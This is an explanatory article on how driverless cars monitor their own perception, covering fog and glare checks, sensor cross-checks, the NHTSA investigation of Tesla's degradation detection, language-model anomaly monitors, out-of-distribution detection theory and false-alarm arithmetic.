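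Fog needs a different measurement, because it hides distant things more than near ones. In uniform fog, the contrast of an object against its background falls with distance d:

C(d) = C₀ · exp(−βd)

Here C₀ is the contrast close up and β measures how thick the fog is. A common definition of visibility is the distance at which 5% of the contrast remains, which is ln 20 / β, or about 3/β. Suppose the lane markings have a contrast of 0.5 at 10 metres and 0.25 at 30 metres. The contrast halves over 20 metres, so β is about 0.035 per metre and visibility is about 86 metres. The calculation assumes that the markings are equally bright and the fog equally thick everywhere. A dust cloud across the road violates the second assumption, since the air near the car may be clear until the car enters the cloud.

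Glare is easier to predict than dust because software can calculate the sun's position relative to the camera from the time and the car's location and heading. This calculation does not predict reflections from a wet road or a shop window.

A vehicle can check its lidar by counting the pulses that return and measuring where they came from. In fog, droplets reflect some pulses from just in front of the sensor, and fewer return from distant surfaces. Open country also returns few pulses, so a low count is ambiguous without information about what should be there. Radar passes through fog and dust much better than light does, but wet snow or mud on the radar's cover can weaken the signal.

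### When camera, lidar and radar disagree

A cross-sensor check takes the objects or raw measurements from each sensor, aligns them in space and time, and reports any mismatches. Suppose a camera's focal length is 1,000 pixels and the detector draws a box 100 pixels tall around what it labels a pedestrian. An object of height H at distance d appears 1,000 × H/d pixels tall. If lidar measures 17 metres to the object, the object is 1.7 metres tall, which is plausible for a pedestrian. If lidar measures 60 metres, the object is 6 metres tall and is probably a picture on a billboard.

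The comparison depends on how accurately the sensors are aligned. An error of half a degree in the angle between two sensors shifts an object's apparent position sideways by almost 90 centimetres at a distance of 100 metres, enough to assign a pedestrian's lidar points to a lamp post next to her. Small or distant objects may also produce too few lidar points to compare.

When two sensors disagree, the car cannot tell from the disagreement alone which one is wrong. Radar gets strong echoes from bridges and metal signs, and many radars measure height poorly, so a car that braked for every stationary echo would brake for harmless objects. If the car instead waits for the camera to confirm each echo, the radar cannot help when the camera is blind. A third sensor allows a majority vote, but the vote fails if the same weather has disabled two of the three.

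Shared causes of failure also undermine the usual argument for redundancy. If a camera and a lidar each miss 1% of obstacles and their misses are independent, both miss one obstacle in 10,000. Suppose, however, that 1% of obstacles appear in thick fog, where the camera misses half of them and the lidar a fifth. Even if the misses are independent within the fog, both sensors miss a tenth of the obstacles there. Those misses alone amount to one in 1,000 of all obstacles, ten times the earlier figure, although each sensor may still miss only 1% overall.

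### Comparing the scene with the map and with the last frame

Many driverless cars carry a detailed map of lanes, kerbs, signs and traffic lights. A map check uses the vehicle's estimated position to compare current detections with the map, and lists the differences. If the map contains a stop sign 40 metres ahead and the detector reports none, the planner can still slow the vehicle down. The check can also flag an unexpected object, such as a traffic light over a lane where the map has no junction.

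A difference between the map and what the car perceives can mean that perception has failed, that the position estimate is wrong or that the road has changed. Roadworks create many real differences, so a car that gave the map priority over its cameras would perform worst there. The map also contains only fixed features, so it can't help the car detect someone pushing a pram.

Physics helps with moving objects. Tracking software predicts where each object should be in the next frame and compares the prediction with the new measurement. For a distance, the usual test is

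d² = (z − ẑ)² / S

where z is the measured distance, ẑ is the predicted one and S is the normal variance of the difference between them. Suppose the software predicts that a cyclist will be 30 metres away, the detector reports 36 metres, and differences normally have a standard deviation of 2 metres. Then d² is 36/4 = 9. If the errors follow a bell curve, d² exceeds 3.84 only 5% of the time, so the software has reason to distrust either the measurement or the track. The formula is a one-dimensional version of the Mahalanobis distance, applied to a physical prediction instead of the training images.

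Repeated changes in a system's label for an approaching object are a strong sign of trouble. This sign was available for several seconds before an Uber test car struck and killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona, in 2018. According to the US National Transportation Safety Board's 2019 report, the system first detected her 5.6 seconds before impact, then switched between classifying her as a vehicle, a bicycle and an unknown object. Each time the label changed, the system discarded her earlier positions, so it never predicted that she would cross the car's path.

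Checks that compare measurements over time have two weaknesses. A child who runs out from behind a van has no earlier track to compare with, so software that rejects implausible measurements may discard the first frames that show her. These checks also don't detect steady errors, such as a detector missing the same pedestrian in every frame, because the output stays consistent.

### Staying inside the operational design domain

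An ODD monitor compares a measurement of each condition the developers listed with the permitted range, and reports whether the vehicle is inside the range, outside it or close to an edge. Position, time of day and speed are easy to measure. Rain is harder, because a windscreen sensor measures drops on the glass rather than the important effect, which is how far the cameras can see. Road grip is harder still, because a car gets the most information about it when braking or turning hard.

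Some conditions, such as flooded roads and closed construction zones, have no dedicated sensor. To enforce a rule against driving in them, the vehicle has to recognise them, usually with the same cameras and networks that the monitor is meant to check. Waymo's 2026 recalls over flooded roads and construction zones involved such conditions.

A list of separate limits can also miss combinations. A developer may have tested light rain and low sun and permitted both, yet together they turn the road surface into a mirror. A limit that depends on what the car is doing deals with this better than a fixed list. At speed v, with a delay t before braking and a deceleration a, a car needs this distance to stop:

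D = v·t + v²/(2a)

At 90 kilometres per hour (25 metres per second), with a delay of half a second and a deceleration of 5 metres per second squared, the stopping distance D is 75 metres. This speed may be unsafe even in fog with 86 metres of visibility, because visibility is defined as the distance at which 5% of the original contrast remains, and a detector may need far more contrast than that to find a person in dark clothing. If it can find her only within 50 metres, the car has to slow to about 72 kilometres per hour, where D is 50 metres, and even then there is no margin. The monitor therefore needs an estimate of the detector's range in the present conditions, which developers can get only by testing the detector in fog, dust and glare.

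### Tesla's degradation detection

Tesla's Full Self-Driving (FSD) uses only cameras to monitor the road ahead, so it depends heavily on recognizing when their view is impaired. Software that Tesla and its regulator call *degradation detection* is meant to detect poor visibility and alert the driver, not to stop the car by itself. Because FSD is a Level 2 system, the driver supervises it and has to act on the alert.

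The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US car-safety regulator, has been investigating Tesla's Full Self-Driving (FSD) system since October 2024. Its first document on the case, *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions* (2024), lists four crashes in which a Tesla using FSD had entered an area of sun glare, fog, airborne dust or similar conditions. On 18 March 2026, NHTSA upgraded the case to an engineering analysis, numbered EA26002. Electrek's *NHTSA targets Tesla’s ‘Radar Saves Us’ document in FSD crash probe* (2026) describes this as the last stage before the agency either closes a case or pushes for a recall.

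| | October 2024 | March 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Vehicles covered (estimate) | 2,410,002 | 3,203,754 |
| Crashes | 4 | 9 |
| People killed | 1 | 1 |
| People injured | 1 | 1 |
| Alleged problem | FSD's engineering controls fail to react appropriately to reduced visibility | Degradation detection fails to detect a degraded state and warn the driver appropriately |

NHTSA's *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions* (2026), which opened the new stage, traces the degradation detection to Tesla's move from radar to cameras alone, which began in mid-2021. The fatal crash happened on 28 November 2023. A 2021 Model Y hit a pedestrian in Rimrock, Arizona (Fortune, 2024). Tesla reported the crash to NHTSA seven months later, on 27 June 2024, and began developing an update to the detection system the next day. In March 2026 NHTSA still did not know when Tesla had released the update or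 which cars had it.

In the crashes that NHTSA reviewed, the system did not detect common conditions that impaired the cameras, or did not alert the driver until immediately before the crash. Tesla's responses revealed additional crashes in similar surroundings with the same failures. In each of those, FSD had lost track of a vehicle ahead or had never detected it. A driver who needs 1.5 seconds to react cannot brake before impact if the warning comes only one second ahead.

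Tesla's own analysis found that the update "may have affected" three of the nine crashes had it been installed. That is a weak result for a fix, because Tesla did not identify even a possible effect in the other six, and an effect could be as small as an earlier warning that still came too late. NHTSA is concerned about the system "both as originally deployed and later updated", and plans to analyse six more recent incidents that may be related.

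The crash count can't give a failure rate, because nobody outside Tesla knows how many miles FSD has driven in fog or glare, or how often its alerts prompted a driver to take over in time, since a successful warning leaves no crash report. The agency also believes crashes may have been under-reported, because Tesla told it that limits in the company's data and labelling had prevented it from uniformly identifying all crashes with FSD engaged.

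### What the regulator asked Tesla in July 2026

NHTSA's *Information Request ID EA26002-01* (2026), a letter dated 2 July 2026, makes 24 requests, several of which specify what anyone would need to know to judge such a monitor. The agency asks how long the system takes to recognise fog, dust or glare after it first comes into view, and how long it then takes to issue an alert and to make any decision to disengage. It also asks for the time between the alert and the disengagement, and whether the car slows, brakes or steers at or before disengagement. It requests the maximum distances at which the sensors can detect and classify objects in clear conditions, fog, smoke and glare. The letter excludes conditions that the car can clear for itself, such as ordinary rain with wipers or darkness with headlights.

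At least part of the detection system appears to be trained on data. NHTSA asks about two programs, "Legacy Vision Failsafe" and "Vision Failsafe Ranker". It requests the size of their training and test sets, the number of examples with fog, glare or dust, the threshold at which each program triggers, and their counts of correct alarms, false alarms and missed detections. If the training data contained few dust clouds, for instance, the detection system could fail in the same conditions as the driving network it monitors.

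The agency also asks whether Tesla's changes since April 2023 to reduce false detections of poor visibility, and the needless braking they cause, increased the number of missed detections. It also wants to know why a 2024 update changed the "FSD Degraded" alert from red to yellow and removed its chime. A silent yellow symbol is easy to miss for someone looking out at a bright, hazy road, although fewer and gentler alerts are less irritating and drivers learn to ignore alarms that are usually wrong.

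Drivers' reactions depend partly on what they believe the car can do. NHTSA writes that drivers in the nine crashes may not have known that conditions had impaired FSD, or that they were responsible for intervening. The agency lists fifteen public statements by Tesla and its chief executive, Elon Musk, and asks whether each implies more capability than the system has. In one, Tesla claims that "FSD Supervised can drive in whiteout conditions". Musk also wrote that FSD "can operate in all conditions", in reply to a post with a video that described its problems in fog, rain and direct sunlight.

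In the letter, the agency also demands everything related to an internal Tesla document titled "Radar Saves Us", which it considers relevant to Tesla's understanding of the limits of a camera-only system. The document's contents are not public, so Electrek is guessing from the title when it says the document almost certainly shows radar catching situations that cameras miss. In private messages that Electrek published in 2025, Musk conceded that "vision with high-resolution radar would be better than pure vision", but argued that no such radar existed when Tesla made the change and that ordinary radar added more noise than information.

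Musk's argument has some merit when the cameras work well, because a noisy second sensor can cause false braking more often than it prevents a crash. The argument is much weaker in the conditions under investigation. When dust or glare has wiped out most of the camera's signal, even a poor measurement from a second sensor of the distance to the car ahead may be the best one available. This benefit would barely show up in a comparison averaged over all driving, because such conditions make up a small share of it.

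Tesla's alternative is to improve the cameras. It announced on an earnings call in April 2025 that it had developed "direct photon-counting". According to NHTSA's closing document for the first stage of the case (2026), Tesla claims this eliminates the degradation caused by glare. In its July letter, NHTSA asks for the tests behind the claim and the hardware and software versions that use the method. Even if it works against glare, better processing of light cannot recover an object when fog or dust blocks almost all the light from it.

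Tesla's answers were due on 12 August 2026, and it faced penalties of up to $27,874 a day if it failed to respond fully. A week before the deadline, Tesla asked for more time on eight requests, including those about the radar document, the individual crashes and the trade-off with false alarms. In its *Memo Granting IR Response Extension Request for EA26002-01* (2026), the agency extended the deadline for those eight to 23 September and kept the original date for the other sixteen. When it granted the extension, the agency had not closed the investigation or sought a recall, though Transport Topics' *NHTSA Escalates Safety Probe of Tesla's 'Full Self-Driving'* (2026) notes that the upgrade could be the basis for one.

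Outsiders may never be able to review much of what Tesla submits. According to NHTSA's *Notice of Confidential Response to Follow Up Email of 7/1/2025* (2025), one of Tesla's 2025 responses was entirely confidential, so no public version exists. In March 2026, Tesla requested similar protection for data on eight incidents (*Request for Confidential Treatment*, 2026).

### Familiar objects in a misleading combination

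A car may brake or hand over to the driver when it encounters a truck carrying switched-off traffic lights on the motorway. This can happen even when the cameras are clean, lidar confirms that the objects are there, the detector correctly labels them as traffic lights, and the car is on a permitted road in good weather. The planner applies the rule that traffic lights govern the road ahead, even though these lights are cargo.

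Elhafsi, Sinha and colleagues (2023), in *Semantic Anomaly Detection with Large Language Models*, call such cases *semantic anomalies*. In two of their examples, Tesla cars disengaged for traffic lights on a truck and braked for pictures of stop signs on billboards. Such anomalies can occur without any single component failing. In the truck example, the system as a whole lacks the knowledge that the lights aren't controlling traffic.

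Elhafsi and colleagues built a monitor that uses an object detector, able to name a wide range of things, to produce a short text description of the scene. The monitor then prompts a large language model to reason through the objects and judge whether anything in the description could make the vehicle behave unsafely. They tested it on a rule-based driving program in simulation and on a robot arm with a learned controller, and found that it could identify semantic anomalies in ways that agreed with human reasoning.

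Simpler checks could also catch the truck carrying traffic lights, because the lights move with the truck and the map shows no junction. But an engineer has to think of the case before writing a rule for it, and that rule would not cover the next unusual combination. A language model is trained on text about trucks, cargo and traffic lights, so it may not need a rule for each combination.

Turning the image into text can introduce new errors. If the detector reports "truck" and "traffic light" without recording that the traffic light is on the truck, the description could fit an ordinary junction. An object the detector misses does not reach the language model. The model may also be too cautious, since almost any street contains something that could conceivably cause an accident.

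Delay is another obstacle. A language model generates its answer one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. If it generates 50 tokens a second and needs 100 to reason through a scene, a car at 50 kilometres per hour travels 28 metres before the answer is complete. *Real-Time Anomaly Detection and Reactive Planning with Large Language Models* (Sinha, Elhafsi and colleagues, 2024) therefore splits the work into a fast stage and a slow one.

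In the fast stage, a language model converts the description of the scene into a vector without generating any text, and the software compares this vector with stored vectors from normal driving. A scene with no close match gets a high anomaly score. This works like the nearest-neighbour OOD score, but because it compares descriptions instead of pixels, a change in the light or the colour of a truck should matter less. Sinha and colleagues found that this check detected anomalies better than asking GPT models to reason about each scene, even when the vectors came from a fairly small model. The check depends on the stored scenes covering normal driving well, because a harmless scene with no close match also gets a high score.

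A high score starts the slow stage, in which a larger language model decides whether the anomaly matters and which fallback to use. Until the model answers, the planner allows only movements that keep the fallbacks possible. For example, if the options are to stop in the lane or pull onto the shoulder, the car must not yet pass the last point from which it could reach the shoulder. This protects the car from the delay only if the fast stage detects the anomaly, the model answers within the time allowed, and at least one of the prepared fallbacks is suitable.

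Later work drops the text description and uses the image directly. *Vision Foundation Model Embedding-Based Semantic Anomaly Detection* (Ronecker, Foutter and colleagues, 2025) compares vectors for parts of an image with stored vectors from normal scenes. The best version first outlined each object, then filtered out likely false alarms. On simulated anomalies, it performed about as well as GPT-4o, OpenAI's main model of 2024, and showed where in the image the anomaly was. A planner could use that location to leave more room on one side.

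Brusnicki, Pop and colleagues (2025) tested vision-language models on real driving images in *SAVANT*. They had the models describe the street, the infrastructure, the movable objects and the environment separately, then judge the scene as a whole. After further training, an open model with 7 billion parameters found 90.8% of the anomalous scenes and classified 93.8% of all the images correctly. If half the test images were anomalous, these figures imply false alarms on about 3% of normal ones. A car that checked one image a second would raise nearly two false alarms a minute on an ordinary road, unless it waited for the same result from several images, which would add delay.

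## Why monitors miss hazards and raise false alarms

A monitor that does well in tests can still raise false alarms every minute on an ordinary road, or give no warning when a detector misses a pedestrian. Better engineering can remove some causes of these errors, but others arise because familiar data provides little information about unfamiliar inputs, or because hazards are rare.

### When anyone can learn to detect the unfamiliar

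A monitor has to distinguish out-of-distribution (OOD) inputs from in-distribution ones, but its developers usually have only in-distribution examples. In *Is Out-of-Distribution Detection Learnable?*, Fang, Li and colleagues (2022) asked when more in-distribution examples can make up for the lack of OOD ones.

In their setting, familiar inputs come from one distribution and unfamiliar inputs from another. A fraction α of the inputs in use is unfamiliar, and the developers know neither α nor the unfamiliar distribution. An algorithm A receives a set S of n familiar examples and returns a rule that classifies familiar inputs and rejects the rest. The risk R(h) of a rule h is its average loss on the mixture, for example the share of inputs it handles wrongly. The task is learnable if some algorithm satisfies

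E[R(A(S)) − inf R(h)] ≤ ε(n)

where inf R(h) is the lowest risk that any available rule can reach, and ε(n) shrinks to zero as n grows. The same ε(n) must hold for every pair of distributions under consideration.

If every pair is possible, no algorithm can do this. Suppose half of the familiar frames and half of the unfamiliar ones are identical white-outs. If 10% of all frames are unfamiliar, a rule that accepts white-outs errs on 5% of frames, and a rule that rejects them errs on 45%. If 90% are unfamiliar, the error rates swap. The training examples are all familiar, so they are the same in both cases, and an algorithm cannot learn from them which rule is better, however many it has.

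*On the Learnability of Out-of-distribution Detection* (Fang, Li and colleagues, 2024), the extended version of the work, proves a second impossibility result, this time for distributions that share no inputs. It covers sets of rules with a finite VC dimension. The VC dimension is the largest number of inputs that the rules can label in every possible combination. Most neural networks have a finite one, which normally guarantees that learning is possible in ordinary classification. That guarantee fails here because a finite training set leaves gaps, and an input in a gap may be either unfamiliar or a familiar one that the developers didn't collect.

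Learning becomes possible under further conditions, such as a finite number of possible inputs combined with a set of rules rich enough to divide them in almost any way. Digital images are finite in number, but a colour image of 1280 × 720 pixels can take 256^2,764,800 different values, so this helps little in practice. A more realistic condition is a limited number of possible familiar distributions, since developers train on a limited number of datasets. Learning is then possible exactly when, for each of these distributions, a single rule comes close to the lowest risk on the familiar data and on every unfamiliar distribution that might accompany it. Fang and colleagues conclude that nobody should expect "a universally working OOD detection algorithm".

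*A Closer Look at the Learnability of Out-of-Distribution (OOD) Detection* (Garov and Chaudhuri, 2025) offers the best reply to the impossibility results. Existing monitors do reasonably well on many benchmarks, so real data may have helpful properties that those results leave out. The paper uses a definition of learnability from *probably approximately correct* (PAC) learning, which requires that, for any ε and δ, some number of examples N(ε, δ) is enough to come within ε of the lowest risk with probability at least 1 − δ.

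Garov and Chaudhuri confirm that a monitor can't always learn to tell familiar inputs from unfamiliar ones, even when their distributions don't overlap. But if every unfamiliar input is more than a distance τ from every familiar one, a monitor can accept inputs within τ of a training example and reject the rest. It then never accepts an unfamiliar input, and it raises fewer false alarms as the examples fill the familiar region. If that region has a bounded size, developers can calculate in advance how many examples they need. A monitor can also learn to separate distributions that don't overlap if the density of either is smooth enough.

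This is close to the nearest-neighbour score and gives that score a theoretical basis. However, filling a region ten times as wide as τ in each of d directions takes roughly 10^d examples, which is far too many to collect for several hundred features, even if real images vary in far fewer directions. There may also be no gap of width τ in real traffic, since an image of a child crouching behind a bin bag may differ by only a few pixels from an image of the bag alone.

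### Why density models gave house numbers high scores

Instead of measuring distances, developers can train a generative model to estimate each image's probability density, or likelihood, and reject images with low values. In *Do Deep Generative Models Know What They Don't Know?*, Nalisnick, Matsukawa and colleagues (2018) found that this method can fail completely. They trained Glow, a network that can compute this density exactly, on the small photographs of CIFAR-10. They then compared new CIFAR-10 photographs with pictures of house numbers, using bits per dimension, where a lower value means a higher density.

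The photographs averaged 3.464 bits per dimension and the house numbers 2.389. Each image has 3,072 values, so the gap adds up to about 3,300 bits, making the density about 2^3,300 times as high for the house numbers. Images of a single flat colour had an even higher density, at 0.589 bits per dimension. Two other kinds of generative model failed in the same way. *Mitigating the Likelihood Paradox in Flow-based OOD Detection* (Kim and Yoon, 2026) cites AUROC values below 10% for the photographs and house numbers, far worse than guessing.

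Nalisnick and colleagues traced the result to variance. Suppose the familiar values of a pixel follow a bell curve with mean 0 and variance 1. The log density is then −x²/2 plus a constant, and the first term averages −0.5 because x² averages 1. Greyer images with the same mean and half the spread have a variance of 0.25, so the term averages −0.125, which is higher because their pixel values are closer to the peak of the curve. The difference is only 0.375 per pixel value, but over 3,072 independent values it multiplies the density by e^1,152.

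House numbers have roughly the same average pixel values as CIFAR-10 but less variance in all three colour channels. The density rose when the researchers made images greyer, as this explanation predicts. The effect also ran in only one direction, since a model trained on house numbers did not give the CIFAR-10 photographs a higher density. Their derivation is approximate, and they completed it only for a simplified version of Glow.

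Kamkari, Ross and colleagues (2024) explain in *A Geometric Explanation of the Likelihood OOD Detection Paradox* that a model can give house numbers a high density yet never generate any, because probability is density multiplied by volume and these images occupy very little volume. In a simple version of their example, 99.9% of the probability is spread over a broad, thin sheet and 0.1% is packed around a line. If the sheet and the line are both 10,000 times as long as they are thick, the density on the line is about ten times that on the sheet, although only one sample in a thousand comes from the line. They propose estimating the number of directions in which images can vary around the input, and accepting the input only if both this number and the density are high. This method matched or beat the best earlier methods that used the same generative models.

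Kim and Yoon use a formula that shows why a more accurate model may not help. Let P be the familiar distribution, Q the unfamiliar one and M the model. The average log density of familiar images minus that of unfamiliar ones is

KL(Q‖M) − KL(P‖M) + H(Q) − H(P)

KL measures how badly the model fits a distribution, and the entropy H measures how varied the distribution is. A perfect model of familiar images makes KL(P‖M) zero, but the total can still be negative if the unfamiliar images are much less varied. Kim and Yoon therefore add noise to each image before computing its density, with more noise for images less similar to stored training images. This corrected the ordering on ten pairs of datasets. But it worked about as well when the density model received only the noise, so the similarity measure evidently accounts for most of the improvement.

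The failure also occurs in newer models. *Out-of-Distribution Detection with a Single Unconditional Diffusion Model* (2024) reports it for a diffusion model, the type behind many image generators. It is not universal, since the variational autoencoder that Henriksson and colleagues tested separated foggy motorway scenes perfectly from clear ones. The side of a white lorry filling the camera's view is a very simple image, and a density model might rate it as highly normal. Anyone who uses a density model in a car should therefore deliberately test it on plain images.

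### Novelty or error

Even a perfect detector of unfamiliar inputs would miss some of a network's errors. Guérin and colleagues simulated such a detector by using the known labels of their test images to reject every unfamiliar image and accept every familiar one. They tested it with two networks and 27 test sets, which contained new classes of object, altered images (brighter, blurred or pixelated) or images changed deliberately to fool a network. In most of the tests with new classes, the detector missed more than 7% of the network's errors, because the network also misclassified familiar images. On the other test sets, it usually missed a larger share of the errors and also rejected many images that the network had classified correctly.

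The rankings of real monitors also changed, and the best monitor for detecting novelty was not always the best for catching errors. Guérin and colleagues therefore want developers to judge monitors by the errors they catch. Dario and colleagues agree and call OOD detection "at best, a rough proxy" for errors. Focusing on errors also suggests an easy improvement, which is to leave images the network misclassifies out of the monitor's reference data. One network misclassified only 127 of its 50,000 training images. In tests on all the networks, leaving out such images let a simple monitor catch 77% of errors instead of 75%, with almost no loss of precision.

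There are still three arguments for novelty detection. Measuring errors requires test images with known answers, and developers tend to collect these for situations they have already thought of. When an object belongs to none of a network's classes, every answer the network can give is wrong, so rejecting the object is always right. A correct answer on a very strange input may be luck. These arguments justify including unfamiliar images in the tests, which Guérin and colleagues also recommend, but they don't justify counting a correct answer as a failure.

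Judging monitors by how well they predict a detector's errors gives more relevant results, though often much worse ones. Yatbaz, Koufos and Dianati (2026), in *TRIM*, trained a monitor to predict when a lidar detector misses a road user in a corridor 50 metres long and 11 metres wide ahead of the car. The monitor uses simple statistics of the detector's internal values over four frames. On 150 scenes of real driving, its AUROC was 0.704. To catch 95% of the frames with a miss, it had to flag 75.9% of the frames without one. To catch 99%, every version they tested had to flag more than 90% of the frames without a miss.

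About 15% of the frames contained a miss, so if the monitor were set to catch 95% of those frames, only 18% of its alarms would be correct, barely better than flagging frames at random. A monitor based on the detector's highest confidence score did worse than chance, probably because frames with a miss tend to contain more objects, which raises the top score. Yatbaz and colleagues present their monitor as an additional signal that takes little compute, not as a safety mechanism that can work alone.

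### Rare hazards and frequent alarms

Most frames in ordinary driving are harmless, so even a small false-alarm rate produces many more false alarms than real ones. If a fraction π of frames is dangerous, and a monitor flags a fraction d of the dangerous frames and a fraction a of the harmless ones, the probability that an alarm is real is

P = πd / [πd + (1 − π)a]

Suppose one frame in 100,000 is dangerous, and the monitor flags 95% of dangerous frames (d) and 5% of harmless ones (a). In a million frames, it catches nine or ten of the ten dangerous ones and flags about 50,000 harmless ones, so about 0.02% of its alarms are for dangerous frames. At 10 frames a second, a dangerous frame occurs on average once every 2.8 hours, and the monitor raises about 1,800 false alarms an hour, or one every two seconds.

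The rate of one in 100,000 is invented, and dangerous frames may well be more common in dense city traffic. But even if one frame in 1,000 were dangerous, fewer than 2% of alarms would be real. A vehicle that only slows a little in response to an alarm can tolerate far more false alarms than one that stops.

Developers can also raise the alarm threshold. For half of the alarms to be real at the original hazard rate, the monitor could flag only about one harmless frame in 100,000. Showing this with 95% confidence takes about 300,000 independent harmless frames without a false alarm. The public road-anomaly test sets are too small for this, with at most a few hundred images each.

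### What several frames add

A common remedy is to raise an alarm only after several flagged frames in a row. False alarms tend to persist because the same odd shadow stays in view, so this works less well than it would if errors in successive frames were independent. With independent errors and a 5% false alarm rate, the probability of three in a row would be 0.05³, or one in 8,000. The table compares independent errors with a case in which each false alarm has a 90% chance of continuing into the next frame. In both cases the monitor flags 5% of harmless frames, and a run of consecutive flagged frames counts as one alarm.

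| Flagged frames required | Added delay | Hazards caught without further delay, if misses are independent | False alarms an hour, if independent | False alarms an hour, if persistent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | None | 95% | 1,710 | 180 |
| 3 | 0.2 s | 86% | 4 | 146 |
| 5 | 0.4 s | 77% | 0.01 | 118 |

Requiring five frames before raising an alarm adds 0.4 seconds of delay. It eliminates almost all false alarms if errors are independent from one frame to the next, but only about a third of them if errors persist.

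Real errors cluster in time. *MTBF Model for AVs* (2022) examined 25,200 lidar frames and found 17 with a serious missed object, all from just three events that lasted about a second each on average. Whether errors persist depends on the cause. *The missing link* (2021) gives the example of a car that misjudges the position of an oncoming vehicle. The errors in successive frames may be independent if rain causes them, but not if the cause is the other vehicle's reflective paint, because the paint is still there in the next frame.

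Clustering matters even more for missed detections. *Explaining Unreliable Perception in Automated Driving* (2025) describes a tracker that drops a stopped car after nine consecutive misses, and five more misses then lead to a crash. If the detector misses the car in 10% of frames independently, the probability of 14 misses in a row is 10⁻¹⁴. If the average miss rate is still 10% but each miss has a 90% chance of being followed by another, the probability is about 2.5%. *Modeling Perception Errors towards Robust Decision Making in Autonomous Vehicles* (2020) reports a similar result from simulations of a car following another vehicle. Raising the average detection rate above about 75% prevented no further collisions, while the length of the gaps in detection had a much larger effect.

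Software can combine frames in a better way than counting consecutive alarms. Guo and Su (2026), in *Latent Dynamics-Aware OOD Monitoring for Trajectory Prediction with Provable Guarantees*, monitor the errors of a network that predicts where other vehicles will go. These errors alternate between a low and a high level even in familiar traffic, so a high error alone is weak evidence of a problem. Their monitor divides the errors into blocks and measures how far each block's pattern differs from the normal one. It adds up the differences:

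W_k = max(0, W_(k−1) + D_k − ζ)

D_k is the difference for block k, and ζ is an allowance for normal variation. The sum W_k stays near zero in normal traffic and rises when the differences keep exceeding ζ. The monitor raises an alarm when W_k exceeds a threshold. A higher threshold makes false alarms rarer but delays detection, and the method has mathematical bounds on both the false alarm rate and the delay.

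On nuScenes, a city-driving dataset, this monitor had a false-alarm rate of 31% at 95% detection, compared with 65% for the better of two methods that judge each moment separately and 43% for the best earlier sequential method. But the error in a three-second forecast is fully known only three seconds later, and the monitor cannot assess forecasts for a pedestrian whom perception never detected. Using several frames helped much less with missed objects. At 95% detection, Yatbaz and colleagues' monitor had a false-alarm rate of 81.8% with one frame and 75.9% with four.

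### Blind spots that a monitor shares with the network

A monitor trained on the same data as the network it checks can fail on the same inputs, just as thick fog can make a camera and a lidar miss the same obstacle.

In *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions*, Li, Lu and colleagues (2025) trained a network to distinguish aeroplanes, cats and trucks, then tested it on dogs. Training did not require the network to learn what distinguishes a dog from a cat, so dogs and cats had overlapping feature vectors. The Mahalanobis score, which uses those vectors, separated dogs from the familiar images with an AUROC of only 0.537, where 0.5 is chance.

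To estimate how much better any score could do, one study trained a simple classifier on the features of both familiar and unfamiliar images, an advantage no real monitor has. Even with features from a very large network trained on internet-scale data, the classifier's AUROC was below 95% on a difficult test set, where 100% is perfect. The classifier could draw only straight boundaries, so a more flexible one might do better.

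Using an ensemble does not reliably solve the problem. Nalisnick and colleagues trained five copies of Glow from different starting weights and averaged their densities, but the house numbers still received higher densities than the photographs. Li and colleagues argue that networks trained on a larger amount of familiar data agree with each other more, even about unfamiliar inputs. In one of their experiments, a monitor based on this kind of uncertainty became worse at detecting unfamiliar images as the training set grew.

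The best remedy is to give the monitor information that the network lacks. Zimmermann and colleagues used a general vision network for this, although the benefit shrank on new kinds of image. *Connected Dependability Cage* (2026) compares the outputs of two different perception models in a vehicle and flags disagreements. The evaluation covers only a few staged scenes, so it gives no rates of missed detections or false alarms. The system also has an anomaly monitor, which stopped flagging one scene after the team retrained it on a recording of that scene. The scene is now familiar, but this does not prove that the vehicle handles it safely.

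### What calibration can guarantee

*Conformal prediction* sets a threshold with a guaranteed error rate, however good or bad the score is. Suppose developers collect nine independent frames in which the detector missed a pedestrian, and the lowest danger score the monitor gave them is 0.20. They set the alarm to go off at 0.20 or above. If the next such frame comes from the same conditions, its score is equally likely to have any rank among the ten. The alarm fails to go off only if that score is the lowest, which has a probability of at most 1 in 10. With 99 frames, a threshold at the fifth-lowest score lowers this limit to 5 in 100.

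The guarantee requires no assumptions about the network or the shape of the distribution, but it does not improve the score. If the monitor shares the network's blind spots, the threshold has to be very low to catch 95% of the errors, and false alarms become very common, as they did for Yatbaz and colleagues' monitor. Developers can instead calibrate on harmless frames to limit false alarms, but this gives no guarantee about missed detections.

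The 10% is also an average over all the sets of nine frames the developers might have collected, and an unlucky set gives a higher rate. A PAC bound accounts for this with a confidence level. If the threshold is the lowest of n scores from independent frames, the probability that the true miss rate exceeds ε is at most (1 − ε)^n. For ε = 5% and n = 59, this is just under 5%, so developers can have 95% confidence that the monitor misses no more than 5% of such errors. To have 99% confidence that it misses no more than 1%, they need 459 frames.

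Both guarantees require the calibration frames to represent future ones. Fifty-nine frames from one video of one pedestrian contain little more information than one frame, because their errors are not independent. Changing conditions are a more serious problem. Suppose a monitor is calibrated to miss 5% of errors in dry weather. If 10% of errors now occur in snow and the monitor detects none of them, the overall miss rate is 0.9 × 5% + 10% = 14.5%. In general, the miss rate can rise by as much as the total variation distance between the old and new conditions, which is the largest change in the probability of any event.

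Including snow in the calibration data does not fully solve this. If 5% of the errors occur in snow, a monitor can miss all of them, catch all the others, and still meet an overall limit of 5% missed errors. Developers can calibrate the monitor separately for each kind of weather, but they need enough examples of each. They can also give more weight to calibration frames that resemble the current conditions, but this fails for conditions that are absent from the data. A third method adjusts the threshold during driving whenever the monitor makes a mistake. This requires the vehicle to identify the mistake, and it may have no record of a pedestrian whom both the detector and the monitor missed.

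## How an alarm becomes a decision to slow, stop or continue

A calibrated threshold controls how often a monitor raises an alarm, but it does not determine what the car should do next. The planner has to choose a response while the evidence is incomplete and the possible hazard is getting closer.

### Weighing a needless stop against a missed hazard

Let p be the probability that the hazard behind an alarm is real, C_miss the cost of driving on into a real hazard, and C_stop the cost of stopping for nothing. If a timely stop for a real hazard costs almost nothing, stopping is the better choice on average when

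p · C_miss > (1 − p) · C_stop

which is the same as p > C_stop / (C_stop + C_miss). If a missed hazard is 1,000 times as costly as a needless stop, the car should stop whenever p is above about 0.1%.

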